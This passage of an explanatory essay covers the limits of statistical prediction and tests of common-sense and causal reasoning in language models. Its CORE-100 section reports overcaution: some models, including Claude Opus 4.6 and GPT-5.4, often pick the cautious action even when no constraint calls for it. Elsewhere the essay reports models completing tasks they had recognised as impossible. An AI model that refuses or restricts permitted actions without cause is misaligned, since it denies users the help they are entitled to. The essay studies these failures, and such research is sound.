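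Arnold Ventures replied that courts can consider local factors when they decide which release conditions go with each score. Courts can do this only if they have measured what the scores mean locally.

### Good test scores that do not carry over

Developers usually test a model on cases they held back from training. Those cases come from the same hospitals or courts as the training data, and often from the same years, so a model can do well on them by relying on patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

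In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned to tell stars from moons by their position, which worked as well as shape on every training picture.

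Shortcuts in real systems are harder to spot. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognize cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach, and a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The program had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scans, and its predictions were based largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. More scans from the same hospitals probably wouldn't have fixed this, because they would have contained the same tokens.

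Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The experimenters had at first thought the rats were using slight differences in the walls' color.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a program trained twice on the same data often has different faults each time. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-back cases. These models can behave very differently under other conditions, and which one the developer gets depends on chance.

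Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, each sick person infects β others a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of sick people therefore grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D. This rate can be estimated from the first weeks of data, but β and D cannot. The rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early data, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be sick at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

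Medical software has the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers that started the last stage of training. The versions' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one.

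If some versions handle the new camera better than others, a developer can test for that and pick a good one, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce accuracy on the old cameras. But the developer has to anticipate the new camera. Without such tests, the problem may appear only once the system is in use, as happened with a sepsis warning tool that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted.

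### The broken leg

Better testing can prepare a model for a new camera, but not for everything that may happen to one person. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts a man's weekly visit to the cinema very accurately. Anyone who knows that he has broken his leg this week will ignore the formula.

The formula has no input for broken legs, and adding one would hardly help, because too few people in any sample have a leg in plaster for the records to show how it affects their evenings. People don't need such records, because they have the everyday knowledge that the critics of AI call common sense. They know how a broken leg affects walking and what a trip to the cinema involves.

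Meehl's book is better known for its review of about 20 studies that compared the predictions of experts, such as clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical rules. In nearly all of them, the rules did as well as the experts or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) confirmed this by combining 136 studies of predictions about health and behavior. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. The experts' level of experience made no consistent difference, and they did relatively worse when their evidence included an interview.

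Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl explained in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts rarely beat a formula by overriding it when they think they have found a broken leg, because they see too many exceptions. Suppose a formula makes the right yes-or-no prediction for 80 people out of 100, and an expert reverses it for 20 of them. If she chose those 20 at random, she would catch about 4 of the formula's 20 mistakes. Even if she has real insight and catches 8, she spoils 12 correct predictions, so the number of correct ones falls from 80 to 76. To beat the formula, she has to be right in more than half of her reversals.

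A broken leg passes that test easily, because it is nearly conclusive and anyone can check it. A defendant's sullen manner may feel just as decisive to an observer, but it is much weaker evidence. The same arithmetic applies to judges who override a risk score and to managers who override a hiring test. An institution could therefore allow overrides only for facts that the model lacks and that someone else can verify, and then count how often the overrides are right.

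### How far anyone can predict a life

A formula can predict better than an expert and still predict badly. The best-known test of how well anyone can predict people's lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The challenge used data from a study that had followed thousands of US children from their birth around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, given the children tests and visited their homes.

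The organizers gave participants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship it had suffered
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

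Participants saw the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest. In 2017, 160 teams sent in valid entries, many of them using machine learning.

The organizers scored the entries by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for every family. A score of 0 means the model does no better than the average, and 1 means perfect prediction. The county's table of defendants has an R² of about 0.12 on its own records. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best entries in the Challenge reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and only 0.03 for job loss.

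These winners were only somewhat better than a formula with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The teams also failed on the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes.

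A model with a low R² can still be useful. The county's table has an R² of only 0.12, and it still separates a group with a 50% chance of arrest from one with a 10% chance. But when R² is low, predictions about individuals will often be far off. Salganik and colleagues caution that their result covers six outcomes in one study, but they think it should concern policymakers who use such models in criminal justice and child protection. They advise these policymakers to check first whether a complex model beats a simple one.

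For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much higher or lower than the best model predicted. Several children's circumstances resembled Meehl's broken leg example. One boy, whom they call Charles, went to school online. In the term whose grades were being predicted, he took his classes in the basement, where he often played video games. No survey at age 9 could have recorded this. His grade average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother noticed and ended the basement lessons.

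In other cases the survey included a relevant question, but the answer captured too little detail. At age 9, a girl called Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The model had predicted an average of 2.71, and she got 1.25.

Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts:

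expected squared error = average variance of Y among people with the same X + average squared gap between the true mean for those people and the prediction

They call the first part irreducible error, because no method can remove it without changing the inputs or the outcome being predicted. Charles's case is an example. The second part is learning error, which arises because the model estimates the averages imperfectly. Data on more families would shrink the learning error but not the irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would shrink the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because the number of possible kinds of family would grow enormously. Even if all 12,942 variables had only two values, they would allow 2<sup>12,942</sup> combinations, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions by people to suffer from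 the same problems, so the results are no reason to trust a caseworker's forecast more.

### More data and newer models

The Challenge tested only six outcomes, and others might have been easier to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For the median outcome, the whole procedure improved R² by 0.01 over a model with a single input.

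Prediction in practice may be easier or harder than it was for Cantrell and colleagues. They predicted six years ahead, while many social services predict weeks or months ahead, when less can intervene. But their training and test data came from the same generation of children, so their models were not tested under changed conditions. They also left out the newest methods.

Data on more people does not solve the problem either. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. One part used government registers covering almost 6 million people, and the other used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it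 picked had one. The best survey model identified 66%, and about 91% of the people it picked had a child.

Part of the survey's advantage came from its higher base rate, since 22% of its respondents had a child, compared with 15% of the people in the registers. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the register model still did no better. The survey, unlike the registers, asked people whether they intended to have children. A formula based on that answer alone beat most of the survey models that the contestants submitted. Beyond about 100,000 people, adding more made little difference to the register model.

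Newer kinds of model did not help in that contest. One team adapted life2vec, a network of the type used in language models. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) had used it to predict early death from Danish register data. Another team adapted a language model. Both scored 0.57 on F1, a measure that combines the two percentages above, against 0.59 for the winning set of decision trees. Chance limits how accurate any prediction can be, because couples who try for a child may not conceive in time. Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, pregnancy and failures of contraception, and estimated that the highest achievable F1 on the register data is between 0.88 and 0.96. Much of the models' error must therefore come from missing information, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance.

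There is also evidence that language models can improve such forecasts. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey as sequences of events and fine-tuned a language model on them. Given part of a person's history, the model correctly predicted both the next event and the age at which it happened in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional model. Most of the gain was in timing, since the figures for the type of event alone were 61.6% and 58.2%. Some of these events follow each other almost automatically, as when someone who has started military service later finishes it. Predicting an eviction six years ahead is harder, and LifeSentence was not tested on the outcomes that the 160 teams failed to predict accurately.

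## Common sense in language models

The formula that predicted a man's cinema visits had no input for a broken leg. A language model doesn't need one, because its training text describes many people with broken legs and what they cannot do. But it may fail to use that knowledge when a question doesn't point to it. AI researchers struggled with this problem long before language models existed.

### The frame problem, Cyc and Winograd schemas

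In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which arises when a program reasons in formal logic about the effects of actions. A program with the rule that painting a door red makes it red can't deduce that the door is still in the same wall, unless someone adds that painting doesn't move doors. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 statements about what stays the same. Logicians later found shorter ways to write these statements, but a broader difficulty remained. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) explains it as the lack of a principled way for a system to tell which unstated facts matter.

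In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing down everyday knowledge. Its staff entered facts and rules by hand, for example that people stop buying things when they die. Cyc grew to millions of entries and found some commercial uses, but it never produced the general common sense that Lenat wanted.

In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed a test that he named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In a typical question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to decide what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", the answer is the suitcase. The sentences came in pairs like this so that grammar alone would not reveal the answer.

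In the first contest, in 2016, the best program got 58% right. By 2019 several language models with extra training on similar sentences were scoring above 90%, and Davis, Marcus and colleagues later called their history of the test *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. But a Winograd schema gives the reader a lot of help. The word "big" shows that size matters, and the sentence names both candidates, while everyday questions often leave out the fact that decides the answer.

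### The car-wash question

On February 15, 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question he had asked four chat assistants. He wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away, and he asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. An unstated fact that decides the right answer, like this one, is a hidden constraint.

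Opper, a company that sells access to many language models through one service, then tried the question on 53 of them. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models chose "drive" on a single try. Over ten tries, only five chose it every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), and 33 never did.

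Most wrong answers argued that a short walk saves fuel. Some right answers relied on equally poor reasoning. Two models from the search company Perplexity recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later tries, one of them repeated this argument every time but concluded that the user should walk.

Opper also had a survey company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich had expected a far higher share. The participants had two buttons and no context, so some of those who didn't choose it may have answered without thinking. GPT-5 chose "drive" at a similar rate, in seven of its ten tries, but this shows that one model's answers varied when the question was repeated, whereas the survey measured disagreement among people.

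Jo looked for instructions that would fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, trying each version 20 times with a car wash 100 meters away. Without instructions, the model never recommended driving. When Jo added facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it recommended driving 6 times. When Jo instead told it to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it recommended driving 17 times. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those trials, and in terms of the person in the three failures.

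The model usually recommended walking even when the prompt said where the car was, so the missing fact was not the main obstacle. The fix was also less reliable in longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the same kind of instruction worked in all 100 tries when used alone. It worked in 0 of 20 tries inside one longer prompt and 6 of 20 inside another, both of the sort that companies use in their products.

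### Testing both sides of a pair

A model that recommends driving to a nearby car wash may have accounted for the need to bring the car, or it may simply favor driving. Changing the purpose of the trip tests which explanation is right. Someone going there to buy a gift card should walk, and a model that still recommends driving was probably not reasoning about the car.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CORE-100, a set of 100 such paired tests. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the best answer, because a couch is too heavy to carry. The researchers drafted 141 scenarios with the help of a language model and gave them to 22 trained raters. They kept a pair only if at least four of five raters agreed on the best action in each version and two other raters agreed that only the intended fact had changed.

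Let pA be how often a model picks the action that the constraint requires when the constraint applies. Let pR be how often it picks that same action after the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

A perfect model has an S of 1. A model that always recommends driving would score 100% on questions like the original car-wash question, but its pA and pR are both 1, so its S is 0.

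The size of this error is easy to calculate. Accuracy over both sides of the pairs is ½(pA + 1 − pR). Subtracting it from accuracy on the constraint side alone gives

pA − ½(pA + 1 − pR) = ½[pR − (1 − pA)]

Here pR is the rate at which the model applies a constraint that is absent, and 1 − pA is the rate at which it misses one that is present. A one-sided test therefore overrates any model that makes the first mistake more often than the second. All ten models that Li and colleagues tested in July 2026 made the first mistake more often.

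| Model | Constraint applies (pA) | Constraint removed (pR) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.637 |
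| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint but came only fourth, because in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the cautious action both times. GPT-5.4 did this in 29 pairs. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, and by less than the margin of error. The raters' score is somewhat too high, because the same ratings were also used to choose which pairs to keep.

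The models rarely missed a constraint unless it required something to be present, like the car at the car wash. On the 16 pairs of this kind, they chose the required action 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% or more on every other kind. Li and colleagues conclude that the leading models have not solved the car-wash problem, but their results by model are more mixed. When the constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these questions right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96% right, while GPT-5.4 got 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%.

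Earlier models did badly on such questions too. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 brainteasers, including whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. The best model got 80.3% right overall, but the models averaged 40% on the five questions about objects that must be present. Tang describes the questions as trivial for people but has no human scores, and the car-wash survey is a reason to check that claim.

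Testing with paired questions also changes how well proposed fixes appear to work. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions, such as listing the conditions for reaching the goal, on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly raised selectivity, and only by 0.04. Another instruction told models to imagine that the most important object or place was missing. It cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53 because the model began to apply constraints that were not there, while its accuracy on the other question in each pair hardly changed. Jo's experiment had no gift-card version, so we can't tell whether the successful instruction would also have produced advice to drive to buy a gift card.

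Automatic grading can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues also tested versions of their questions without the hidden constraint. When they told a grading model about the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to these versions as wrong.

### How distance outweighs the car

Li and colleagues could directly measure the probability of each answer for seven models whose weights are public. They calculated a score, s = ln(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive"), for trips of 10 meters to 100 kilometers to a car wash and, for comparison, to a coffee shop. A positive score means that the model gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive".

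If the need for the car governed the decision, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance, and roughly flat. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop score. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97, and the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount:

s(car wash, distance) ≈ s(coffee shop, distance) − constant

The table gives the shortest distance tested at which each model preferred driving.

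| Model | To the coffee shop | To the car wash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | never, up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m |

The hidden constraint affects the answer, since every model switches to driving at a shorter distance for the car wash. But it works like an input in a scoring formula, and a strong enough input on the other side can outweigh it. GPT-OSS-120B prefers driving to the car wash at every distance only because it has little preference for walking, even for coffee 10 meters away. Many rules in medicine and law are not supposed to be outweighed in this way. For example, a severe allergy rules out a drug however well the drug would otherwise work.

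These curves show which word a model favors before it has written any reasoning, so they may not describe a model that works through the problem first. The way the question is asked matters too. When Opper asked GPT-OSS-120B for a choice and a reason, it chose "drive" in only one of ten tries. Still, misleading details had a similar effect on 14 models that answered freely. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 19 scenarios, and average accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the misleading detail became weaker.

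### Knowledge that models have but do not apply

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that a task is impossible. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 number-heavy requests for a plan or a calculation. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips it will take. In another, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not go on to do the calculation.

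The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed on 54.8% of the requests, and eight models passed on fewer than 30%. These figures are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues chose the requests to make models fail. They tried each draft on strong models, kept drafts that produced failures, and rewrote those in which a model had spotted the problem too easily. Four of the 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, were used to test the drafts.

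Models often detected the impossible step in a request but did the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of the requests. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked only about the impossible step, leaving out the errand and its numbers. The models then answered correctly in 90% to 96.5% of cases.

This supports the view that models usually have the knowledge and fail to apply it, but the follow-up covered only cases in which the model had already shown some awareness of the problem. It left out cases in which the model never mentioned the problem, where a lack of knowledge is more likely.

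Every request in the SaliTrap test is impossible, and a model passes by objecting. A short instruction to check first whether the task was possible raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate from 13.4% to 42.5%, and GLM-5.1's from 25.9% to 57.4%. But a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score, so part of the gain could come from a greater tendency to object to any request. Only a matching set of possible tasks could rule that out.

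Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of two small open models as they processed questions with and without a constraint. The probe distinguished the two kinds of question with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, but the strength of the signal it detected was only weakly related to the model's answer.

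The researchers then copied internal activity from a version of the question that stated the constraint into one that did not. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by nearly 600 on average. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. So the information was present in both models, but it did not seem to drive the decision in GPT-OSS-20B, at least at the point where the researchers intervened. A probe may also pick up differences in wording unrelated to the constraint, and results from two small models are weak evidence about the largest ones.

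### Why one model can lead one test and fail another

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first of ten models on CORE-100 but tenth of twelve on SaliTrap. Of the four models tested on both, the two DeepSeek models did best on CORE-100 and worst on SaliTrap.

| Model | CORE-100 selectivity | SaliTrap pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.876 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.843 | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.816 | 44.5% |
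| GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 41.2% |

How the researchers chose the questions explains some of the low scores on SaliTrap, but not the models' ranking. They used neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor DeepSeek V4 Pro to select the questions, yet Opus passed three times as often as DeepSeek.

A more likely explanation is that the tests require different responses. CORE-100 gives a model two actions to choose from, one of which is right. SaliTrap gives it a request it should object to, and surrounds the problem with an average of six numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the problem but completed the task anyway on 33.2% of the requests. If those counted as passes, its score would rise from 14.4% to 47.6%. It may therefore be more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to finish whatever task it is given. Testing this guess would require running the same scenarios in both formats.

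The term "common sense" may cover unrelated abilities, such as choosing the right one of two actions and telling a user that a plan is impossible. In Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), a report on a workshop about testing AI, the information scientist Angelina Wang, one of the organizers, says that benchmarks measure specific tasks well but not underlying traits. Another organizer, Olawale Salaudeen, warns against treating two unrelated things as one because they share a name.

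### The newest models

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have not been tested on CORE-100 or SaliTrap. Scores on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks, give some idea of the trend. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by November 2025, and Claude Fable later scored 81.9%. People scored 83.7%. A statement on the SimpleBench website that people outperformed every model had been crossed out by November 2026.

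The human score is a rough one. It comes from nine people, who according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* answered only some of the questions.

The car-wash question partly supports Marcus and Davis's prediction that new mistakes would appear as fast as developers fixed old ones. Most models got it wrong, seven years after models had solved the Winograd schemas. But several models already answered it correctly when it became famous. Later models' training text may include discussions of it, so a right answer to the original question is no longer good evidence of common sense. A new pair of questions built on the same idea is a better test.

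### From puzzles to real decisions

The failure rates in these tests don't apply to courts or hospitals. SaliTrap's requests are unusually misleading, while CORE-100 leaves out scenarios on which people might reasonably disagree, even though sensitive decisions involve many disputed facts. For example, Li and colleagues dropped a scenario about treating a fracture at an urgent-care clinic because many such clinics treat simple fractures.

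A real case file may also contain the decisive fact. When Li and colleagues added a clause that spelled out the constraint, for example that the couch was too heavy to carry, all ten models chose the right action at least 95% of the time. But that clause gives the consequence as well as the fact. Jo's prompt included only the fact that the car was in the driveway, so the model had to infer why this mattered, and it usually failed to. A probation officer's note that a defendant was in hospital on the day of a missed hearing is more like Jo's prompt, because the reader still has to infer that the absence is poor evidence of a plan to flee.

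The tests are a better guide to the kinds of mistake to look for. A model may give a prominent number, such as a risk score, more weight than a fact that should have decided the case. It may give different recommendations on the same file on different days, or follow an instruction in a short prompt but not in a long one. It may also be too cautious. A test made up only of dangerous defendants would not reveal this, because a model that recommended detention whenever a file mentioned violence would score very well.

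High scores on puzzles don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for employees. The result doesn't show that a lack of common sense was the cause.

An institution can get more direct evidence by testing a model on pairs made from its own past cases, as researchers have begun to do in medicine. A court could run the same file through the model with and without the hospital note and check whether the recommendation changes. It could then replace the note with an irrelevant one, such as the color of the defendant's car, which should not change the recommendation. The court could also have judges read the same files to measure how often they miss the note.

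## Causal and explanatory reasoning in language models

The common-sense tests mostly show whether a model uses knowledge it already has. Some critics make the stronger claim that language models lack certain kinds of reasoning altogether. Some say the models repeat causal statements from their training text and cannot reason about causes. Others say they cannot form explanations, because machine learning is a kind of induction. Both claims are older than today's strongest models, but they rest on arguments about how such models learn, so a new release would not automatically refute them.

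### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots*, by Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), starts from the causal hierarchy theorem. According to this theorem, records of what happened almost never settle every question about what an action would cause. Language models often answer causal questions correctly, although the theorem seems to imply that they can't, since they learn from text and run no experiments.

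Zečević and colleagues explain this with the example of altitude and temperature. A scientist can work out that altitude affects temperature by analyzing measurements from many places, given suitable assumptions, and anyone else can read it in Wikipedia. There the fact is a string of words, and a program can learn that these words go together as it learns any other regularity in text. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because someone else has already inferred the causal relationship and written it down.

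From this they conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the answer was in its training text, and repeating it was the best way to reduce the model's training error. They call such models "causal parrots". The conjecture would also explain why models make causal mistakes, since the training text contains false causal claims too.

Zečević and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models answer causal questions by repeating causal facts from their training text. A proof would have to identify where those facts came from, show that repeating them minimized the training error, and show that models do repeat them. They consider the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so they tested only the third.

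In one test, Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-3 and GPT-4 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got them all right. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training, because they had posted an earlier version of their paper online. But they also asked six questions about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, which they do not list among the questions that may have leaked. GPT-3 got none of these right and GPT-4 got all six.

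Six questions are very few, but they show where the conjecture becomes hard to state precisely. No encyclopedia describes what a Quab causes, so if GPT-4 learned from many texts that causes form chains and applied this to new words, it did more than repeat a fact. One could still say that it was following a pattern in its training data, but one could say the same of a student who learned logic from a textbook.

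### The case from abduction

Abduction is reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, such as the clerk's guess that Lee missed three hearings because the letters went to an old address. The clerk can learn how often people miss hearings by counting earlier defendants, but that count doesn't provide the idea of a wrong address. Someone has to think of that explanation and choose it from countless others as worth checking.

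Larson's argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* has five steps:

1. Deduction, induction and abduction are different, and none can be reduced to the others.
2. Understanding everyday language and situations requires abduction.
3. Machine learning is induction.
4. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
5. So more data and larger models will not produce human-level intelligence.

The argument is weakest in its use of step 3. Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit a large number of examples, which can fairly be called induction. But that describes how the model got its weights, and the argument requires a claim about what the model can do with them. A network trained on millions of multiplications may memorize the products or learn a procedure for multiplying. Either would be a result of induction, and only a test on new numbers can show which it has learned.

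The causal parrot argument has the same gap. To close it, researchers need questions that a model cannot answer from memorized training text.

### CLadder

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023 to test causal reasoning, is a program that picks a set of causes and effects, assigns probabilities to them, writes a question in English and calculates the right answer. The questions are of ten types and cover all three of Pearl's levels. Because the program can always write new questions, a model can't simply have memorized them. Jin and colleagues also replaced the nouns with nonsense words and found that accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence that the models weren't just reciting memorized text.

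*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) reproduces a question about a couple and their alarm clock. It gives the chance that the alarm rings in four situations:

| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 8% | 54% |
| Husband sets it | 41% | 86% |

The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time when her husband doesn't and 24% of the time when he does. The question is whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring, apart from his effect on what his wife does.

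To answer, one keeps the wife's behavior as it is when her husband does nothing, and changes only what he does:

0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) ≈ 0.32

The husband directly raises the chance by about 32 percentage points, so the answer is yes. The answer would be no if the question were whether he raises the chance *through* his wife, because she is less likely to set the alarm when he does, and this alone lowers the chance by 23 points.

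Telling these two questions apart is a real test of a model's grasp of causal concepts. But every answer is yes or no, so guessing is right half the time. This example can also be answered without the formula. In both columns of the table, the alarm is more likely to ring when the husband sets it, so the direct effect must be positive whatever the wife does.

### Patterns in the questions

Models have improved greatly on CLadder since 2023. Many researchers have taken this as evidence that models can reason about causes, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) argue against that interpretation in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. They used the generator to write 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 got 81% of them right when it answered directly, and 95% when set to reason first at medium effort.

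They then looked for ways to get the answers without causal reasoning. Many questions ask whether an action makes an outcome more likely, and comparing the first two probabilities in the text almost always gives the right answer, even when the question contains seven. When nothing confounds the action and the outcome, that comparison is the correct causal method. But it made the invented drug described earlier look deadly when the drug was saving lives. A test of causal reasoning should contain many cases where this comparison fails, and CLadder has hardly any.

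Another type of question concerns collider bias, a false link that appears between two unrelated factors when one looks only at cases selected by their common effect. The generator includes a correlation in these questions, but the correct answer depends only on the wording. The answer is always "no" if the question asks whether one factor affects the other and "yes" if it asks whether one has no effect on the other.

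Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, to exploit such patterns. Its inputs were not the text of the questions but features such as a question's length, a few of its probabilities, which of them was larger, and whether it contained words like "increase" or "not". It correctly answered 87% of the questions held back from its training, more than GPT-5.5 did without reasoning.

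Language models can learn the patterns too. Clarke and colleagues tested four open models that had probably never seen CLadder, and they scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 questions with answers, and above 94% after 16,000. CLadder questions have been public since 2023 and many websites have copies, so commercial models may well have been trained on them.

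Clarke and colleagues also removed information that the questions need:

- When they deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.
- When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, so that nobody could calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

Researchers also tested GPT-5.2 by deleting one word or part of a word at a time. The model answered one question correctly in all 100 tries, but when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working" it was wrong nearly every time. On an almost identical question it was right in only 8% of tries, and deleting any one of several unimportant words raised this to nearly 100%.

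Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned the generator's patterns from their training data, and that anyone who credits them with causal reasoning must first rule this out.

### How far the shortcuts explain the scores

The experiments establish that a high CLadder score is poor evidence of causal reasoning. It is less clear whether the models get their scores from the generator's patterns, because some of Clarke and colleagues' own results fit that explanation badly.

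| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, answering directly | GPT-5.5, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an action | 97% | 96% | 99.6% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 57% | 95% |
| Direct effect (as in the alarm question) | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 49% | 70% | 94% |
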